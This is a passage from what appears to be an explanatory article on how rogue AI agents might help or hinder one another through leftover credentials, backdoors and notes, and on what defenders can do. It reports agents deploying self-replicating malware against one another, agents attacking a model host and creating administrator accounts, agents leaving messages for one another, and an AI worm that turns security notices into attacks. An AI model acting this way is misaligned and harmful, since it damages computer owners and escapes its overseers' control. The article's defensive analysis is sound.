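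Lee also said that companies can monitor commercial models and cut off anyone who misuses them. This works only if the companies notice the misuse, and OpenAI was slow to recognize even its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. Attackers can also move to open models, as Anthropic saw some do after Claude's safeguards hindered them, and nobody can switch off a model that people have already downloaded.

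### How one rogue system could hurt another

AI systems with different goals may fight if they want the same machine. Anthropic told three agents running on the same Claude model to rewrite one shared program, each in a different programming language. The agents used self-replicating malware against one another, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. Anthropic designed the test to resemble behavior it had seen in real use. The result suggests that having similar models doesn't guarantee that agents will cooperate. Unrelated rogue systems would have a lasting reason to fight over graphics processors, because a processor running one agent's model has less time for another's.

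One intruder can also alert the owner to others. The July 19 agents benefited from the key material they found, but their unusual activity set off the alarm that exposed the whole incident. OpenAI then removed the administrator accounts that agents had created. Any earlier group still relying on one of those accounts would have lost it because of the later group's carelessness.

Patching has a similar effect. Once one system has used a flaw in public, owners start to fix it, and systems that haven't used it yet lose their chance. But publishing details of the flaw also reveals it to every other attacker. Guan and colleagues' worm could read a public security notice and turn it into a working attack, so one system's discovery could help all the others attack machines whose owners are slow to update.

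As with criminals' malware, whether rogue AI systems help or hinder one another overall probably depends on what they share. A quiet system that steals passwords and moves on could help many others, but one that takes over graphics processors and slows everything down might make the others lose access.

### When an agent can read what another left

Deadhat could use Mydoom's backdoor but could not infer who had made it. An AI agent can read a leftover file, conclude that another agent wrote it, and look for a way to reply. OpenAI found rare cases of this in its old training records.

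*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) explains that reading a file can change what an agent does next, because many agents load files from their workspace straight into the text they reason from. A stranger's notes might save an agent hours of work, but they might also mislead it or lead it to work toward the stranger's goal.

In Anthropic's tests, when small models left notes for later copies of themselves, success at setting up a working AI model on a new device rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. The notes were written for copies with the same task, so whatever an unrelated AI system left behind would probably help less.

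Accidental help between AI systems may therefore soon become deliberate. If two systems find each other's traces and their goals are compatible, they may start leaving messages on purpose, as OpenAI's agents did within days of the first stray file. If their goals conflict, one may delete the other's files or plant false ones. Help would stay accidental longest where a leftover, such as an open port or a bare password, reveals nothing about who left it.

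No published experiment has tested whether agents from different developers can help one another without coordinating. Researchers could give such agents unrelated tasks on the same isolated network, one after another. They would wipe the machines between agents in half of the runs and leave everything in place in the other half. Comparing the results would show how much later agents benefited from what earlier ones left behind, and the agents' records would show how often one noticed another and tried to make contact.

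### What defenders can do about shared leftovers

Defenders can remove what the next intruder could use even if they don't know whether it will be a person or an AI system. Sabin lists familiar measures, including closing exposed services, replacing leaked passwords and keys, fixing known flaws and limiting what each account can do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that canceling credentials, isolating infected machines and dividing networks into separate parts would still stop an AI worm from spreading, even one that adapts to each target.

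Responding quickly matters most when credentials leak. The keys in the CISA leak still worked for 48 hours after the GitHub account went offline, according to KrebsOnSecurity. In Palisade's tests, an AI agent needed 30 to 60 minutes to install a copy of a model. Keys that expire automatically are safer because they stop working even if nobody notices the leak.

CISA said its detailed logs showed that nobody had used the leaked credentials outside its own systems. KrebsOnSecurity's *Lessons Learned from CISA’s Recent GitHub Leak* (2026) also reports that the agency recommended scanning for exposed secrets. An organization without such logs would have to assume that somebody had used the credentials and check everything those credentials could open.

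Cleaning up after one intruder should include looking for others. The FBI's removal of web shells in 2021 and OpenAI's first cleanup of its package server both left ways for intruders to get back in. After a break-in, owners should replace any key the intruder could have reached, even without proof that it was stolen. AI agents that are supposed to work separately shouldn't be able to write files that other agents can read.

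Owners of machines with graphics processors can also watch for large file transfers, unexplained processor use and AI software that nobody remembers installing. Air and colleagues warn that ordinary AI work produces many of the same signs, so alerts would often be false alarms.

Some researchers want to use AI agents for the cleanup. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and fix flaws, and Clark imagines defensive agents that patrol the internet like white blood cells. This could work well inside an organization's own network, but on other people's machines it could cause the same kind of trouble as Welchia, the worm that removed Blaster.

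Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, calls relying only on more secure test environments a "losing battle." In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she argues that agents with the same motives will keep looking for gaps and will be much more capable in six months. She wants developers to train models that aren't motivated to cheat. That would reduce the number of rogue systems, but computer owners would still have to handle the passwords and backdoors that human intruders leave behind.
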